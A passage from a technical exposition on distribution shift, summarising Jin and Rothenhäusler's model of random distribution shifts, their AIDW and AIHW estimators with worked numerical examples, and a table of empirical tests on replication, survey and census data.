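Reddy and colleagues also measure shift by how much information the environment gives about Y once X is known, and about X once Y is known. If either quantity is zero, the corresponding conditional distribution is stable. If both are positive, hidden confounding is possible but not certain. The hospital that tests sparingly would make both positive even without a hidden variable, because its testing policy changes both P(X | Y) and P(Y | X).

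### Many small random changes

Some real shifts may have no single cause worth naming. A hospital's referrals, staffing and local habits differ from another's in countless minor ways. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, treat the combined effect of such differences as random noise in the distribution itself. In their model, the shift has a systematic part, which depends on some of the inputs, X_D, and a random part:

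$$\frac{Q}{P}(x,y)=w_D(x_D)\,\frac{W_j}{\bar W}\qquad\text{for }(x,y)\text{ in cell }j.$$

The cells divide all combinations of inputs and outcomes into J small regions of equal probability. Each cell has an independent random weight W_j, and W̄ is the average of these weights. One cell might contain older patients with severe symptoms and good outcomes, who happen to be slightly more common at the new hospital. Because the cells are defined by outcomes as well as inputs, reweighting them changes both P(X) and P(Y | X).

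In form, every such shift is a free reweighting. What distinguishes it is that the weights have no preferred direction, so their effects mostly cancel. With no systematic part, the mean of any fixed quantity f changes by a random amount with a variance of about

$$v\,\operatorname{Var}_P(f),\qquad v=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(W)}{J}.$$

A worst-case set allows a much larger change in error than a typical random shift produces. Suppose there are 1,000 cells and W has a variance of 1, so that v = 0.001. For a model with an error rate of 25%, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.433, so a typical random shift changes the error rate by about 1.4 percentage points. The Pearson divergence of the same shift is about 1. In a Pearson ball of that radius, the worst-case error rate is 68%. The ball is about large enough to contain the real shift, but its worst case requires all 1,000 small changes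 to raise the error rate.

Random shifts also limit what ordinary reweighting can do. If an analyst weights old records until their inputs match those at the new hospital, some of the weights correct for noise, and the outcomes have shifted in ways that the inputs don't reveal. For this situation Jin and Rothenhäusler propose augmented inverse distance weighting (AIDW). It fits a model of the outcome on the old data, then averages the model's predictions over both hospitals, giving the old one the share

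$$\alpha=\frac{1/n_t}{1/n_s+v+1/n_t},$$

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of old and new records. With 100,000 old records, 1,000 new ones and v = 0.001, the share is about one half. With no random shift it would be 99%. The random part makes the 100,000 old records worth only about 990. They prove that under purely random shift, and with a correct outcome model, this estimate never has a larger variance than one from weights that match the inputs exactly.

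Augmented inverse hybrid weighting (AIHW) adds reweighting for the systematic part. Its diagnostic flags inputs that moved further than random variation would explain. With ten inputs outside X_D, for example, it flags any whose standardised difference exceeds 2.8.

Both methods were tested by using outcomes from one site and inputs from another to estimate an average at the second site, then comparing the estimate with the true figure. The standard methods assumed covariate shift and used either estimated density ratios with an outcome model (AIPW) or weights that balance the inputs.

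| Data | Quantity estimated | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline project: 10 hypotheses, 25 laboratories with 29 populations | Treatment effects | AIDW's error up to 40% below AIPW's for one hypothesis; both standard methods gave intervals that were too narrow |
| 13 survey panels chosen to differ, 4 hypotheses | Treatment effects | AIHW usually had the lowest error, with AIDW close behind; both methods' intervals reached or exceeded the intended 95% coverage |
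| American census data by state | Share of people earning over $50,000 | Both new methods had lower errors than the standard ones; their intervals were still too narrow for several states, including California and New York |

The laboratories in the Pipeline project joined because the project's leader expected the original findings to hold there, so large systematic differences were unlikely, which makes the data an easier test for AIDW. The survey panels are a harder test, and AIDW's good result there suggests that treating a shift as random can work even when the investigators chose the sites to be different. However, all of these tests concern averages rather than changes in a predictor's loss, and none includes a worst-case set or a parametric mechanism shift.

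The census results show a weakness in the model. Jin and Rothenhäusler estimate v from the inputs alone, because the new site's outcomes are unknown, so they assume that the outcome shifts about as strongly as the inputs. They suggest that changes relevant to the outcome may be larger in the census data, which would fit the outcome shifts that Liu and colleagues found between states. Jin and Rothenhäusler propose repeating the analysis with a larger v for the outcome. An analyst would then have to decide how much larger, just as users of a shift set have to choose its radius.
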